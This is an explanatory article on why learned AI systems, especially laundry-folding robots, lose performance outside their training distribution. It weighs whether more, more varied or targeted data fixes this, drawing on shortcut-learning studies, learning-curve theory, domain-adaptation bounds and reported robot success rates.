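# Brittleness of AI systems outside their training distribution, and whether more data removes it

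## What brittleness means and how error falls as data grows

Brittleness, in artificial intelligence, is a marked loss of performance when a system receives inputs unlike the ones it learned from. The word applies to learned systems, whose behaviour comes from examples and not from rules an engineer wrote. A developer collects examples, such as photographs labelled with the objects in them or recordings of a person guiding a robot arm, and an algorithm adjusts the program until its outputs match them. The program then usually does well on further examples from the same source. Ordinary testing gives little information about how it performs on other inputs, because developers commonly draw their test examples at random from the same collection as the training examples.

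The usual remedy is to collect more data. Researchers disagree about whether this removes brittleness or only confines the failures to rarer situations. This matters for any machine that has to work outside a laboratory, because situations that nobody recorded keep arising in homes and on roads.

### A robot that folds white towels

Suppose a company wants a robot to fold towels. An operator guides a robot arm through a thousand folds of white towels, all at one dark table under one lamp. The company uses the recordings to train a robot policy, the learned program that turns camera images and other readings into the robot's movements. The policy's training distribution is the range of situations the examples came from, along with how often each occurs. Here, it consists of white towels, crumpled in various ways, on that table and in that light. A white towel with a slightly new crumple is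 in-distribution. An input is out-of-distribution if the training distribution does not contain it or makes it very unlikely, as with a striped beach towel on a glass table.

If the robot folds 95 of 100 white towels and 40 of 100 striped ones, its generalization gap is 55 percentage points. The gap is the success rate under familiar conditions minus the success rate under unfamiliar ones. The striped test is also zero-shot if the company gave the robot no data from the new setting and did not adjust the robot for it.

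Sinha, Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *A System-Level View on Out-of-Distribution Data in Robotics*, point out that the field has no generally agreed definition of out-of-distribution data and that researchers often leave the meaning implicit. Any two towels differ in some thread, so someone has to decide which differences make a towel out-of-distribution.

A distribution shift is any difference between the situations a system learned from and those it encounters in use. In a covariate shift, the probability p(x) of the inputs changes, while p(y | x), the right answer given the input, stays the same. The striped towel looks new, for example, but the correct way to fold it hasn't changed. Sinha and colleagues give the example of a delivery drone whose vision model learned from daytime images and then has to fly at night. In a concept shift, the right answer changes even when the input is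 the same. If a hotel buys the robot and wants its towels folded in thirds, where the operator always folded them in half, the same camera image now requires a different movement. Concept shift can also happen gradually, as when a drone's motors wear out and the same command no longer produces the same motion.

The two problems have very different implications for the company's data budget. The thousand old recordings are still correct for stripes, though incomplete. For the hotel they are wrong, and another thousand like them would only reinforce the wrong fold.

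A policy with a perfect test score can still fail in new conditions. In every recording the towel was brighter than the table, so the policy may have learned to find the towel by looking for the bright region. If so, it will fail on a white table. Relying on a cue like this is called shortcut learning. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail to transfer to harder conditions. In the paper's demonstration, a simple neural network learned to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. The stars were always at the top right or bottom left of the image, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement, but it fell to random guessing once the researchers broke the link between shape and position. Sorting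 by shape and sorting by position both fit the training pictures, so the pictures gave no basis for picking the rule the researchers intended.

The same thing happens with real data. Geirhos and colleagues describe image classifiers that recognize cows on grass but miss them on a beach, and a pneumonia detector that did surprisingly badly on scans from new hospitals. The detector had learned to identify the hospital, for instance from a metal token visible on the scan, and to base its predictions partly on how common pneumonia was there. Geirhos and colleagues argue that opportunities to learn such shortcuts do not disappear when a dataset merely grows by some orders of magnitude, because systematic biases persist in large collections too. This does not settle how much harm the remaining shortcuts do.

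### Good within bounds, poor outside them

When engineers call a component brittle, they usually mean that it works very well within some bounds and breaks readily beyond them. In *Estimating the Brittleness of AI*, Lohn (2020) applied this definition to deep neural networks, the layered learned programs behind most modern AI, and argued that they do not clearly meet either condition.

Lohn argues that AI systems err too often within the bounds. At the time, the best programs for ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, ranked the correct label first for somewhat under 90% of images. Lohn compared this with the failure rates allowed by safety standards, which in aviation range from one failure in a thousand hours for low-risk functions to one in a billion hours for critical ones. A system that classifies ten images a second makes 36,000 judgements an hour, so it would need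 an accuracy of 0.99999997 to meet even the least strict of these standards. Lohn grants that this is perhaps an unfair target for image classification, and that designers can build a reliable system from less reliable parts. Still, a component that fails about once in ten uses on familiar inputs hardly counts as "highly functioning".

Lohn's second argument concerns what happens past the bounds. He damaged a thousand ImageNet photographs in ten ways, each at ten strengths, and ran five networks on them without retraining. The damage included blur, several kinds of noise, darkening and blocks that covered part of the picture. Under Gaussian blur, accuracy fell roughly in a straight line and levelled off well above chance. The accuracy curves for other kinds of damage had different shapes, and some dropped suddenly. Many small scattered blocks reduced accuracy more than one large block covering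 the same area, and two kinds of speckled noise impaired the networks' recognition more than they impair people's.

For speech, Lohn used published results for Deep Speech 2, a recognition system, and for human transcribers. On one set of clear read speech, the system got 3.1% of words wrong and the humans 5.0%. With American and Canadian accents the figures were 7.9% and 4.9%, and with real background noise they were 21.6% and 11.8%. The system's error rate rose more than the humans' did, but it still got most words right.

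This evidence has limits. Blur can be increased gradually, unlike changes such as a striped towel or a cow on a beach. Average accuracy over a thousand photographs can also fall gradually even if the classification of each one changes abruptly, and a system in use processes inputs one at a time. Lohn did not test people on his damaged images, and he notes that the training data for Deep Speech 2 may have included similar accents and noise. He does establish that the sudden drop in the usual definition is an assumption that needs checking for each system and each kind of change. The word brittleness is still useful without that assumption, because performance can fall markedly without falling suddenly. His first argument is a reason to report performance under familiar conditions alongside every generalization gap, since a system that performs poorly everywhere can also have a small gap.

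### Four things called "more data"

The company with the towel robot can spend money on data in at least four ways, and people call all of them "more data."

Recording ten thousand more folds of the same white towels on the same dark table helps somewhat. Sinha and colleagues observe that a model can err on rare inputs even when the distribution hasn't shifted, because a finite set of examples represents them poorly. An odd crumple that appeared once in the first thousand folds will appear about ten times in the next ten thousand.

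Developers can record more varied data, with different towels, tables, lamps and houses. Variety means how many different places, objects or situations the examples cover, as opposed to how many examples there are. Developers often get most of their variety from pretraining, the first stage of training, which uses large and mixed data. They then fine-tune the model on a smaller set of examples chosen for a task. Sinha and colleagues report that generalization to new conditions often improves most with larger models and larger, more diverse pretraining sets, together with domain knowledge that engineers build in.

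Data collection can target known failures. If a robot fails when folding on white tables, for example, an engineer can record two hundred folds on white tables. Fixing each failure this way takes little effort, but the method works only for failures someone has already found.

Or it can gather data during use, by having robots in customers' homes send back recordings for retraining. This moves the training distribution closer to the conditions in those homes. But unusual situations are as rare in the recordings as they are in daily life, so most recordings show ordinary towels. A person or a program still has to pick out the failures and supply the correct movement.

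*Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies* (Xing, Luo and colleagues, 2025) examines Open X-Embodiment, a pool of more than a million robot recordings from many separate collections. In simulation, three policies trained on the pool were told to put a spoon on a towel. All three consistently went to pick up a coke can instead, a task that occurs only in a different collection from the spoon task. Xing and colleagues trace this to the structure of the data. Each collection has its own cameras, backgrounds and tasks, so a policy can infer the task from the look of the scene and do well in training while ignoring the instruction.

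They put a number on how much the scene gives away. The number is a normalized mutual information, which is 0 when the camera view carries no information about the task and 1 when it settles the task completely. For two collections with nothing in common it equals

4 / (C + 4),

where C adds up the variety (the entropy, in bits) of tasks and of views inside each collection. With one task and one view in each collection, C is 0 and the value is 1. With sixteen equally common tasks and sixteen equally common views in each, freely combined, every one of the four entropies is 4 bits, C is 16, and the value falls to 0.2. Further recordings with the same mix of tasks and views leave C where it was, however many there are.

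Xing and colleagues then tried this on a real arm with two cameras. They fine-tuned π0, a policy pretrained on large robot datasets, on recordings that always paired one camera with one object and its instruction, and the other camera with another object and instruction. When they swapped the pairings, the robot succeeded in 20% of trials. Adding recordings of a third object seen from both cameras raised success on the swapped pairings to 75%. When they instead added computer-generated images of each scene from the other camera's position, success rose to 55%. Adding viewpoints that the tasks didn't share could do harm. In a simulated test, they went from two viewpoints to ten but gave each task a viewpoint of its own, and success out of distribution dropped to zero.

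The physical experiment is small, as Xing and colleagues acknowledge, and they have not tried the remedy on the full pool. But the experiment shows that the number of recordings, or even of viewpoints, can be a poor guide to what a model learns from a dataset.

### The long tail of situations

One can calculate how much harder variety makes learning, at least in a simplified world. Many activities have a long tail of situations that are each rare but together common. A household robot handles bath towels every day, a fitted sheet now and then, and a towel with a hearing aid wrapped in it perhaps once. *Learning Curve Theory* (Hutter, 2021) analyses the simplest learner for such a world, which memorizes the right answer for every situation it has seen and fails on all others.

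Number the situations from the most common to the rarest, and let the k-th have probability

p_k = c · k^−(1+a),

where a is a positive number and c is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. This is a Zipf distribution, a pattern that fits the frequencies of words in a text quite well. A small a means a heavy tail, with much of the total probability in rare situations.

After n examples, the chance that situation k has never come up is (1 − p_k)^n. The learner fails if the next input is situation k and k is still unseen. Summing over all situations gives the expected error:

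E(n) = Σ p_k · (1 − p_k)^n.

Hutter turns the sum into an integral, but a rougher argument gives the same exponent. If p_k is much larger than 1/n, situation k has almost certainly come up already and adds next to nothing to the error. If p_k is much smaller than 1/n, it has almost certainly not come up. The border lies at a rank K where p_K is about 1/n. Setting c · K^−(1+a) equal to 1/n and solving for K shows that K grows as n^(1/(1+a)). The error is then roughly the total probability of all situations beyond K, and that sum shrinks as K^−a. Putting the two together:

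E(n) ≈ constant × n^−(a/(1+a)).

This is a power law, a relation in which multiplying the data by a fixed factor divides the error by a fixed factor. Cutting the error by a factor F takes F^((1+a)/a) times as much data, so the amount needed depends heavily on a. With a = 1, the error falls as one over the square root of n, and a tenfold cut takes 100 times the data. Hutter's constant for this case is about 0.89, which puts the error near 9% after 100 examples and near 0.9% after 10,000. With a = 0.25, the error falls only as n^(-0.2). Halving it takes 32 times the data, a tenfold cut takes 100,000 times, and a second tenfold cut takes another factor of 100,000, or ten billion in all. Doubling the dataset in this case removes about 13% of the remaining errors.

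In a closed world with only m situations, all equally likely, the error after n examples is, by contrast, (1 − 1/m)^n, which falls exponentially as n grows. With ten situations and a hundred examples, it is already below one in ten thousand. More data of the same kind is enough in this case because there are no other situations to encounter.

Hutter also tested the theory on real text, the first 20,469 words of a book. More than half of the different words appeared only once. The learning curve for a word-classification task followed a power law reasonably well, then fell faster than a power law because the sample held only finitely many words. Robotics researchers have since measured power laws on physical robots. A power-law fit does not confirm Hutter's mechanism, because other mechanisms produce curves of the same shape.

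The model's largest omission is learning that carries over from one situation to another. A policy that has folded red, blue and yellow towels will probably manage a green one, but the memorizing learner would treat green as new and fail. Hutter calls his model "totally unrealistic" as a description of deep learning and says he does not know whether the exponent a/(1+a) holds outside it. He suggests that if one could sort inputs in advance into groups so similar that one example serves for the whole group, the analysis would nearly go through, with k referring to groups instead of single situations. Carry-over would then leave less to learn without changing the shape of the curve. But a real network presumably works out its groups from the data and regroups as data accumulate, which Hutter expects to alter the rate.

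Cagnetta, Kang and Wyart (2025), in *Learning curves theory for hierarchically compositional data with power-law distributed features*, argue that memorization alone cannot explain how performance on new inputs improves. They study artificial data in which learning from some examples can carry over to others. A grammar generates the data by expanding a label into a few symbols, each of those into further symbols, and so on down to the visible input. Some expansions are common and others rare, following Zipf's law. A network that learns the expansion rules can handle combinations absent from its training data.

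For the task of naming the label, the error eventually fell as n^−(a/(1+a)), with the same exponent as Hutter's, after an initial stretch whose length depends on the depth and branching of the grammar. For the task of predicting the next symbol, which is how language models train, the exponent depended on the hierarchical structure, and the value of a affected only the details of the curve. A heavy tail therefore does not by itself determine how quickly error falls as data grows. The rate also depends on the task and on what the system learns from each example.

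Leaving out carry-over makes the memorizing learner look worse than a real system, but two smaller simplifications make it look better. The learner needs only one example per situation, whereas real recordings contain mistakes and real policies need repeated examples. Hutter found that unreliable labels add an error floor and another term that shrinks with n, while the power law from the tail remains. The model also assumes that each situation is as frequent in use as in training, so it describes only long-tail failures in an unchanged world. If the company moves its robot from hotels to veterinary clinics, all the p_k change at once.

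### A bound on error in a new setting

For a world that does change, the standard theoretical result is a bound from *A theory of learning from different domains* (Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues, 2010). The paper's example is a spam filter trained on one group of users' mail and then used for a new user. The theorem covers yes-or-no judgements, which for the towel robot could be whether a given point in the image is a corner to grasp.

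Call the old setting S and the new one T. A rule h, one of the rules that the chosen type of program can represent, has error ε_S(h) in the old setting and ε_T(h) in the new. The bound is

ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½ d(S, T) + λ.

The error in the new setting is at most the error in the old one, plus a distance between the two settings, plus the error of the best single rule for both.

Any two rules that the program could represent may disagree more often on old inputs than on new ones, or the reverse. The distance d is twice the largest such difference in disagreement rates over all pairs of rules. It depends only on the inputs, so estimating it doesn't require the right answers in the new setting. Ben-David and colleagues approximate a close relative of d by training a classifier to tell old inputs from new ones. If the classifier cannot separate photographs of the workshop from photographs of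 the hotel, this related distance is small.

The last term, λ, is the smallest value of ε_S + ε_T that any one rule can reach. *KL Guided Domain Adaptation* (2021) states that λ is zero when the right answers are the same in both settings and the program can represent the rule that gives them.

The proof compares h with g, the best joint rule. In the new setting, h can be wrong only where g is wrong or where h and g disagree. By the definition of d, their rate of disagreement is at most ½ d higher in the new setting than in the old one. In the old setting, they can disagree only where one of them is wrong, so their rate of disagreement is at most ε_S(h) + ε_S(g). Adding these terms gives the bound, where λ is the sum of g's error rates in the two settings.

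Suppose, with invented figures, that the robot misjudges 2% of corners in the workshop, that half the distance to the hotel is 30%, and that λ is 4%. The bound on its error in the hotel is then 36%. If the company records enough white towels to bring the workshop error down to 0.2%, the bound falls to 34.2%. More data from the old setting shrinks only the first term, the workshop error. It also makes the estimate of the distance more accurate, but it doesn't reduce the distance itself. More varied training data can shrink the second term, because the old setting then includes inputs like the new ones.

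Examples from the new setting, such as those a company gathers during use, also help. Ben-David and colleagues analyse a learner that minimizes a weighted mix of its errors on the old and new settings, with weight α on the new one. Their result multiplies the distance and λ by 1 − α, so both matter less as the learner gives more weight to new data. But there is little new data early on, and a rule based on a handful of examples is unreliable.

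When the right answers change between settings, λ dominates the bound. If the hotel and workshop show the robot exactly the same images but every judgement should be reversed, any rule that is right in one place is wrong in the other. Its two errors always add up to 1, so the bound guarantees nothing. Ben-David and colleagues state that if no rule does well in both settings, training on the old one alone gives no hope of a good rule for the new one. It is hard to know beforehand whether a rule that does well in both exists. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) finds the same three terms across bounds of this family and classes the last one as impossible to estimate.

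The inequality limits what anyone can guarantee, but it does not prove that the robot will fail. The distance is set by the worst pair of rules among all those the program could represent, and the rule the robot actually learned may be nothing like them. A policy that finds corners by their shape could fold striped towels perfectly, even though any classifier can easily tell stripes from plain white. For large neural networks, which can represent an enormous range of rules, the distance is often close to its maximum, and the right-hand side then reaches 1 or more, which places no limit on the error. In practice, accuracy in a new setting often rises along with accuracy in the old one, and researchers who work on photographs use the term "effective robustness" only for gains beyond that common rise. The theorem allows for all of this and rules out only a guarantee that improvement in the workshop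 will, by itself, carry over to the hotel.

### Tests on models whose training data nobody outside can see

All these definitions refer to the training distribution, which only the developer knows for many important systems. A research group that built its own towel robot can list every table used in the robot's training, but an outsider testing a commercial vision-language model usually has no comparable record. Such a model takes images and text and answers in text.

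*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) scores large AI developers each year on what they disclose. The average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, and training data was among the subjects on which companies disclosed least. Part of the fall may come from changes in the index, which added new indicators and scored some companies for the first time. According to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025), the best of the 13 companies scored around 75 and the middle group around 35.

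This makes a good score hard for an outsider to interpret. A model that answers correctly about a photograph of a cow on a beach may have learned what cows look like, or its training data may have included plenty of cows on beaches, which would make the test in-distribution. A bad score is also ambiguous, since the model may have failed on material that was in its training data. Researchers can rule out exact copies by taking new photographs after a model's release, but they still don't know how many similar photographs the model had already seen.

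## Folding towels in a fixed workplace

In a commercial laundry, a developer can keep nearly everything around a robot constant, including the table, lamps, cameras and type of towel, so the robot's working conditions closely match its training distribution. The way each towel lands in the heap still varies, and this accounts for much of the difficulty. In 2010, a robot took almost 25 minutes to fold one towel. By early 2026, a company was reporting that its robots had folded more than 200,000 towels for paying customers in three months.

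### Why cloth is hard for a robot

A car door has a fixed shape, so once a camera has located three points on it, a program can calculate where all the others are. The parts of a towel can move separately, so the position of one corner is little help in finding the opposite one. In Knowable Magazine's *Need laundry folded?*, the roboticist David Held of Carnegie Mellon University attributes the difficulty more to the many ways fabric can crumple and the many kinds of clothing than to the fabric itself. Denim also takes more force to lift than silk, and a robot may have to handle an item before it can plan a fold.

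Most of a crumpled towel is also hidden under other layers, and a fold can look just like a hem. A robot that mistakes a fold for a hem may pick up two layers at once. Michigan Public's *Robots Are Really Bad At Folding Towels* (2015) describes how hard it is for a robot to tell where one item in a pile ends and the next begins.

Small differences in grip can ruin a fold. BGR's *China's Robot Schools Are Training Humanoids To Fold Clothes And Wipe Tables* quotes Figure, a maker of humanoid robots, as saying that there is no single correct place to hold a towel and that a slight slip of a finger can make it bunch or fall. In the experiments in *Learning to Fold Real Garments with One Arm* (2022), slightly inaccurate movements often changed the cloth so much that the robot had to flatten the garment again. Even a person steering the same arm by remote control reached only 76% of the target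 overlap on average. So part of the problem was using one arm that could only pick up and put down, which more recordings would not have fixed.

A robot can compensate for some of this by watching the cloth as it moves. Knowable Magazine describes a 2024 test in which robots folded a rectangular cloth in half. The score measured how well the halves overlapped, with 1 as a perfect fold. A movement planned in advance scored 0.41, while AdaFold, a method that adjusted the movement partway through, scored 0.83.

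### The Berkeley robot of 2010

Jeremy Maitin-Shepard, Pieter Abbeel and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, programmed a two-armed robot to fold towels it had never handled, using a method they designed by hand. In *Researchers develop a robot that folds towels*, Ness (2010) describes how the robot picked a towel from a heap and turned it slowly in front of two high-resolution cameras, first with one arm and then with the other, until it found two adjacent corners. It then folded the towel on a flat surface, smoothed it after each fold and added it to a stack.

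The hard part was finding the corners and getting a crumpled towel into a known position. Maitin-Shepard told Ness that standard factory techniques could already do the folding from there. Abbeel explains the method in the University of California's *The physics of folding clothes* (2011). For each point in one camera image, the program searched for the same point in an image from another angle. It used the matches to build a three-dimensional map of the towel, then looked for a corner on the map. Matching one pair of images took two or three seconds, but the robot needed many viewpoints, so finding a single corner could take about five minutes, and the robot then had to find a second. *Model Predictive Control for Dynamic Cloth Manipulation* (2022) puts the whole task at almost 25 minutes.

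The robot succeeded in all 50 trials, on towels that varied widely in size, material and appearance. This is a good result, but with only 50 trials, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 6% at the 95% confidence level. The towels were new to the robot, but their colours and patterns made little difference because the program used only geometric cues. A learned policy that finds towels by their brightness, like the one imagined earlier, could fail on towels with unfamiliar colours or patterns.

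This design did not work for clothing, because a rule for finding the corners of a rectangle is no use for a shirt. The Berkeley group wrote another program for garments, which used the lowest point of a hanging garment and its outline when held by two grippers. The program compared these with a model of how cloth hangs, which engineers had to supply, to work out which garment the robot was holding and where the grippers held it.

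Learning from examples made folding faster. SpeedFolding, a later Berkeley system, used a neural network trained on 4,300 human and machine-assisted actions, according to MPR News (2022). It managed 30 to 40 folds an hour, compared with three to six for earlier methods, according to CITRIS's *Goldberg’s AUTOLab breaks robotic laundry-folding speed record* (2022).

### Learning from demonstrations and then from mistakes

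Most current systems are vision-language-action models, which are robot policies that build on a vision-language model and take a written instruction. A developer usually starts from a pretrained model and records people steering the robot's arms through the task. *DeMaVLA* (2026) describes one such system, which used 37 hours of recordings, including 21.9 hours of shirts and 3.0 hours of towels.

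The developer then trains the policy to imitate the operators. In the laundry experiment of *ALOE* (2026), the policy received images from a camera on the robot's head and one on each wrist, and output 14 numbers to command the two arms. It planned 50 small steps at a time but carried out only five before planning again, so it could respond quickly when the cloth moved unexpectedly.

More demonstrations of the same task can help a great deal, but how much depends on the policy. *Experiences from Benchmarking Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotic Manipulation* (2025) compared four policies on folding shorts, with familiar objects in their usual positions. After 100 demonstrations, all four failed in all 50 trials. After 200 demonstrations, Physical Intelligence's π0 succeeded in 52% of trials, while the other three still never succeeded.

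Even in a fixed workplace, a robot trained by imitation can leave its training distribution through its own movements. In *π*0.6*, a paper from Physical Intelligence, Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) note that the errors of such policies compound and that a policy trained only to imitate can at best match its demonstrations. A skilled operator rarely drops a towel or grips two layers, so the recordings contain few examples of either. When the policy makes a small mistake, the cloth takes a shape that the operators seldom produced. The policy is less accurate there and makes a larger mistake.

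To correct this, Amin and colleagues let the robot practise. They label each attempt as a success or a failure, and a person sometimes takes over the arms to show how to recover from a mistake. They then train a second network, called a value function, to estimate how many steps remain before the task is complete, and this estimate rises sharply when a grasp fails.

The estimates make it possible to grade each movement, even within a long attempt that ended well. If R is the estimated number of steps left, the grade for a movement that takes N steps is

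A = R(before) − R(after) − N.

A, which researchers call the advantage, is the number of steps the movement saved compared with the value function's estimate. In an invented example, the estimate before a grasp is that 400 steps remain. If the grasp takes 50 steps and the estimate is then 330, A is 400 − 330 − 50, or +20. If the towel slips during those 50 steps and the estimate rises to 600, A is −250.

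Amin and colleagues turn these grades into a label that marks movements as better or worse. They train the policy on all the recordings, including the bad ones, with the label as an extra input. In use, the robot runs with the label set to "better". The method adds data from the situations that the policy's own errors create, along with examples of how to get out of them. They report that on some of the hardest tasks, which also included making espresso, the method more than doubled the number of tasks completed per hour. It also roughly halved the failure rate, so a robot that had failed on one garment in ten would still fail on about one in twenty.

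Other companies describe similar training. Dyna Robotics, a Californian company, uses a learned model to score its robot's attempts. According to Robotics and Automation News (2025), its system DYNA-1 went from needing frequent human help to running alone for eight hours, and later for more than 24. Popular Science reports that Gobano Robotics, a French startup, starts with human demonstrations, trains its policy in simulation and then adds recordings from real towels.

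### Success rates and their conditions

In February 2026, Epoch AI, a research institute, reviewed the published evidence on what robots can do. Physical Intelligence had reported that its robots succeeded 95% of the time with T-shirts and shorts and 75% of the time with harder items such as jeans, so they failed five times as often with the harder clothes. The robots took about five times as long as a person to fold simple items like towels, and at least ten times as long to fold jeans.

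*A Robot Learns How to Fold Napkins* (Pierce, 2025) describes Dyna's best-known result, in which a robot had to take a napkin from a stack, fold it four times and put it in a bin. Epoch AI and Pierce both report more than 850 napkins in 24 hours, with 99.4% success at 60% of human speed. SiliconANGLE (2025), which calls the run an internal test, reports more than 700. Dyna Robotics (2025) announced the result as evidence that the system was ready for commercial use.

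A success rate of 99.4% over 850 napkins means about five failures. With so few, the true failure rate could be anywhere from roughly 0.2% to 1.4%, if the failures were independent. The speed is also hard to interpret. The robot averaged about one napkin every 100 seconds. If that was 60% of human speed, a person would need about a minute per napkin, which seems slow for four folds.

Dyna's commercial work is better evidence of endurance. Epoch AI reports that over three months at Monster Laundry, the company's robot folded more than 200,000 towels for ten commercial clients, and that 99% were acceptable. Those figures imply an average of more than 2,000 towels a day and about 2,000 rejected towels in total. heise online reports that Dyna's robots run for up to 16 hours a day at customers' sites, but says the success rate of over 99% comes from the company's internal tests.

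In 2026, Gobano claimed that during an 18-hour shift in a French industrial laundry, its robot took white towels from a heap and folded them with 99.5% success, at 68% of a human worker's throughput. Popular Science presents these as the company's own figures.

Ranking these systems by percentage would be misleading because "success" has no standard definition. *DeMaVLA* counts a fold as successful if the robot finishes the whole procedure within five minutes. *FASTER* (2026) scores towel folding by stages and gives half a point for a grasp that takes several attempts, up to five. *ALOE* treats an empty grasp, repeated shaking or gripping several layers as a failure during training. If a robot drops a towel twice and then folds it neatly, the fold could therefore count as a success, earn partial credit or count as a failure. Dyna's 99% acceptance rate at the laundry measures finished towels,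 not how many attempts each one took.

### Five failures in a thousand towels

Suppose a robot folds 99.5% of towels successfully and a laundry gives it 1,000. It will fail on about five. The chance of getting through all 1,000 without a failure is 0.995^1000, or about 0.7%, so the laundry has to plan for failures. At 100 towels an hour, the robot fails once every two hours on average.

If the robot cannot detect these failures, someone has to inspect 1,000 towels to find the five bad ones. A towel caught in a gripper can also stop the work until a person frees it. An employee therefore has to stay for the whole shift, despite having very little to do for most of it.

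If the robot detects each failure and puts the towel back in the heap, the laundry loses about three minutes to five extra folds. Assuming that a retry also succeeds 99.5% of the time, the expected number of towels that fail twice is

1,000 × 0.005² = 0.025,

or one in every 40,000. Nobody has to stand by for that.

Detection doesn't have to be perfect. If it misses one failure in ten, one bad towel reaches the stack for every 2,000 the robot folds. If it also rejects 1% of good folds, the robot refolds about ten towels unnecessarily, which takes six minutes. Unnecessary refolding is a much smaller problem than a missed failure, so a strict standard makes sense.

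Retries only work this well if the failures are mostly bad luck. The robot may fail every time on a towel with a torn hem. If it keeps putting such towels back, they will make up most of the heap towards the end of the shift. The long tail is still there, but it is easier to manage, because the laundry can limit the number of attempts and have an employee deal with a reject bin once a day.

Gobano's robot behaves much like the one in this example. Popular Science reports that it returns a difficult towel to the unfolded pile to try again later, without calling a person. It matters considerably whether such a towel counts as a failure in the 99.5% figure, but the magazine doesn't specify. Dyna's napkin run had a handful of failures but no human interventions, so the failures evidently didn't stop the work.

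*Learning to Fold* (Larchenko, 2026) describes automatic failure detection in more detail, in a system entered in a garment-folding competition. The network that chose the robot's movements also predicted whether the attempt would succeed, and Larchenko used these predictions to spot failures as they happened. The system came first among 62 teams in the simulated round and second in the final on real robots. However, Larchenko ran few controlled comparisons and says the work does not establish which parts of the system were necessary.

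Retrying can also hide a weakness, so a laundry manager would want to know the robot's success rate both with and without retries. A robot that succeeds on 93% of single attempts, but detects every failure and retries once, finishes 1 − 0.07², or 99.5%, of its towels. If the laundry changes the lighting and the failure detection stops working, the rate drops to 93%, even if the robot folds as well as before.

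Isaac 0, a home robot from the San Francisco company Weave Robotics, costs about $8,000 and folds a load of laundry in 30 to 90 minutes. When a task is too complicated for the robot, a Weave employee can take control remotely, and the company uses the intervention to teach the robot, according to Gamereactor's *You need a laundry robot*. Weave therefore needs staff on standby, though the owner doesn't have to be. One operator might cover many homes if calls are rare, so the cost of the service depends heavily on how often the robot needs help. KTVU's *San Francisco tech company debuts laundry-folding robot* reports that Isaac 0 can fold most clothing, towels and pillowcases, but not bedsheets or large blankets.

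### Reliable on a few items in one place

Epoch AI grades folding basic laundry as "Validated in lab", the middle of its five grades. The grade covers T-shirts, trousers, sheets and sweaters as well as towels. Epoch AI takes Dyna's laundry work as evidence that sustained operation is feasible for uniform items, but notes that nobody has deployed a robot commercially for the full range. It assessed published evidence and did not test the robots itself, so the figures are the companies' own.

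The results from Dyna's laundry work and Gobano's shift are evidence of in-distribution reliability. *Spatially Grounded Latent Lookahead for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) describes a clothes-folding policy that learned from 6.5 hours of demonstrations and was tested on new arrangements of the same objects. The paper states explicitly that such tests measure generalization to unseen arrangements, not to new objects or other out-of-distribution conditions. A shift spent folding white towels at the usual table is the same kind of test, so it doesn't measure a generalization gap.

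A fixed workplace is also the setting where more data of the same kind should help most. Crumples vary endlessly, but many are similar enough for a policy to apply what it has learned to new ones, and the laundry keeps striped beach towels and unfamiliar tables away from the robot. These conditions are fairly close to the closed world in which Hutter's memorizing learner improves quickly. Some towels will still have torn hems, but they are few and can go in a reject bin.

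Laundries have long relied on this kind of control to use much less flexible machines. According to the International Federation of Robotics' *Intelligent robots for commercial laundries* (2023), they already had folding machines, and people mainly fed in the crumpled towels and sheets. A robot from the German startup Sewts now does the feeding, at an average of 500 to 600 textiles an hour. A general-purpose arm that folds white towels all day competes with this equipment. Its main advantage would be that it could switch to other items or workplaces, which a shift spent on white towels does not test.

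Sunday Robotics claims 99.1% success at folding laundry in unfamiliar homes, according to News Anyway's *Sunday Robotics Home Robot Folds Clothes in Unfamiliar Houses with 99.1% Success* (2026). In August 2026, Dyna Robotics (2026) announced DYNA-2, which it trained on more than a million hours of video filmed from people's point of view. The company says the model can learn a task with only hours of extra training on site.

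## Folding and tidying in homes the robot has never seen

In a laundry, every towel can be folded on the same table, but a home robot has to use whatever bed or table the family owns, with unfamiliar towels and lighting. Almost any house is out-of-distribution for a policy trained in a single room. Developers have responded by recording examples in many more places or adding broad pretraining, then testing the robot in rooms absent from its data. The most informative experiments train the same policy several times on different data, because a single success rate in a new house doesn't show what produced it.

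### More places or more repetitions

In *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2024), Lin and colleagues used more than 15,000 trials on a physical robot arm to separate the effect of variety in the training data from the effect of quantity. They recorded the training examples with a hand-held gripper, which a person can use in any room without a robot. One task was to pick up a capped bottle, tip it over a mug and stand it on a red coaster. The other was to place a computer mouse on a mouse pad, facing forward.

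The researchers trained separate policies on 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 objects, then did the same for places, and then for pairs in which every place had its own object. They always tested a policy on objects or places that were not in its training data. Testers gave each step of a task up to three points, and the score is the total divided by the maximum, so it falls between 0 and 1. They ran the competing policies in shuffled order from identical starting positions, so that a tester's expectations could not favour one policy.

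The hardest test changed the place and the object together. After training on one pair, the robot scored 0.05 at pouring and 0.13 with the mouse. After training on 32 pairs, it scored 0.88 and 0.92. The shortfall from a perfect score fell roughly as a power law in the number of pairs, N:

1 − score ≈ β · N^−α.

Here β is a constant, and α determines how quickly the shortfall shrinks. A straight-line fit to the logarithms of the published scores gives an α of about 0.58 for pouring and 0.68 for the mouse. Doubling the number of pairs removes about a third of the shortfall in pouring and slightly more with the mouse. Cutting the shortfall tenfold takes about 53 times as many pairs for pouring and 29 times as many for the mouse. The value of α was about 0.70 for both tasks when only the object was new, but 0.84 for pouring and 0.47 for the mouse when only the place was new. The difficulty of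 a new place therefore seems to depend a good deal on the task.

Each of these exponents comes from six points that do not lie neatly on a line. On the mouse task, going from one pair to two barely helped, while going from 16 to 32 cut the shortfall by more than half. Lin and colleagues extrapolate that the mouse task would need 1,191 pairs, 37 times their largest dataset, to reach a score of 0.99, but they did not test this prediction. They acknowledge that six points are too few to estimate an error floor, a level below which adding places would not reduce the shortfall.

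Extra demonstrations in the same places soon stopped helping. With 16 places and 64 objects held fixed, the pouring score rose from 0.48 with 64 demonstrations to 0.78 with 800, but was 0.73 with 6,400. The mouse score levelled off at about the same point. Adding places and objects did help. With roughly 450 demonstrations in total, the mouse policy scored 0.39 when they came from four place-object pairs and 0.85 when they came from 32. Lin and colleagues recommend visiting as many places as possible and collecting about 50 demonstrations with one object in each, though they expect more delicate tasks to need more.

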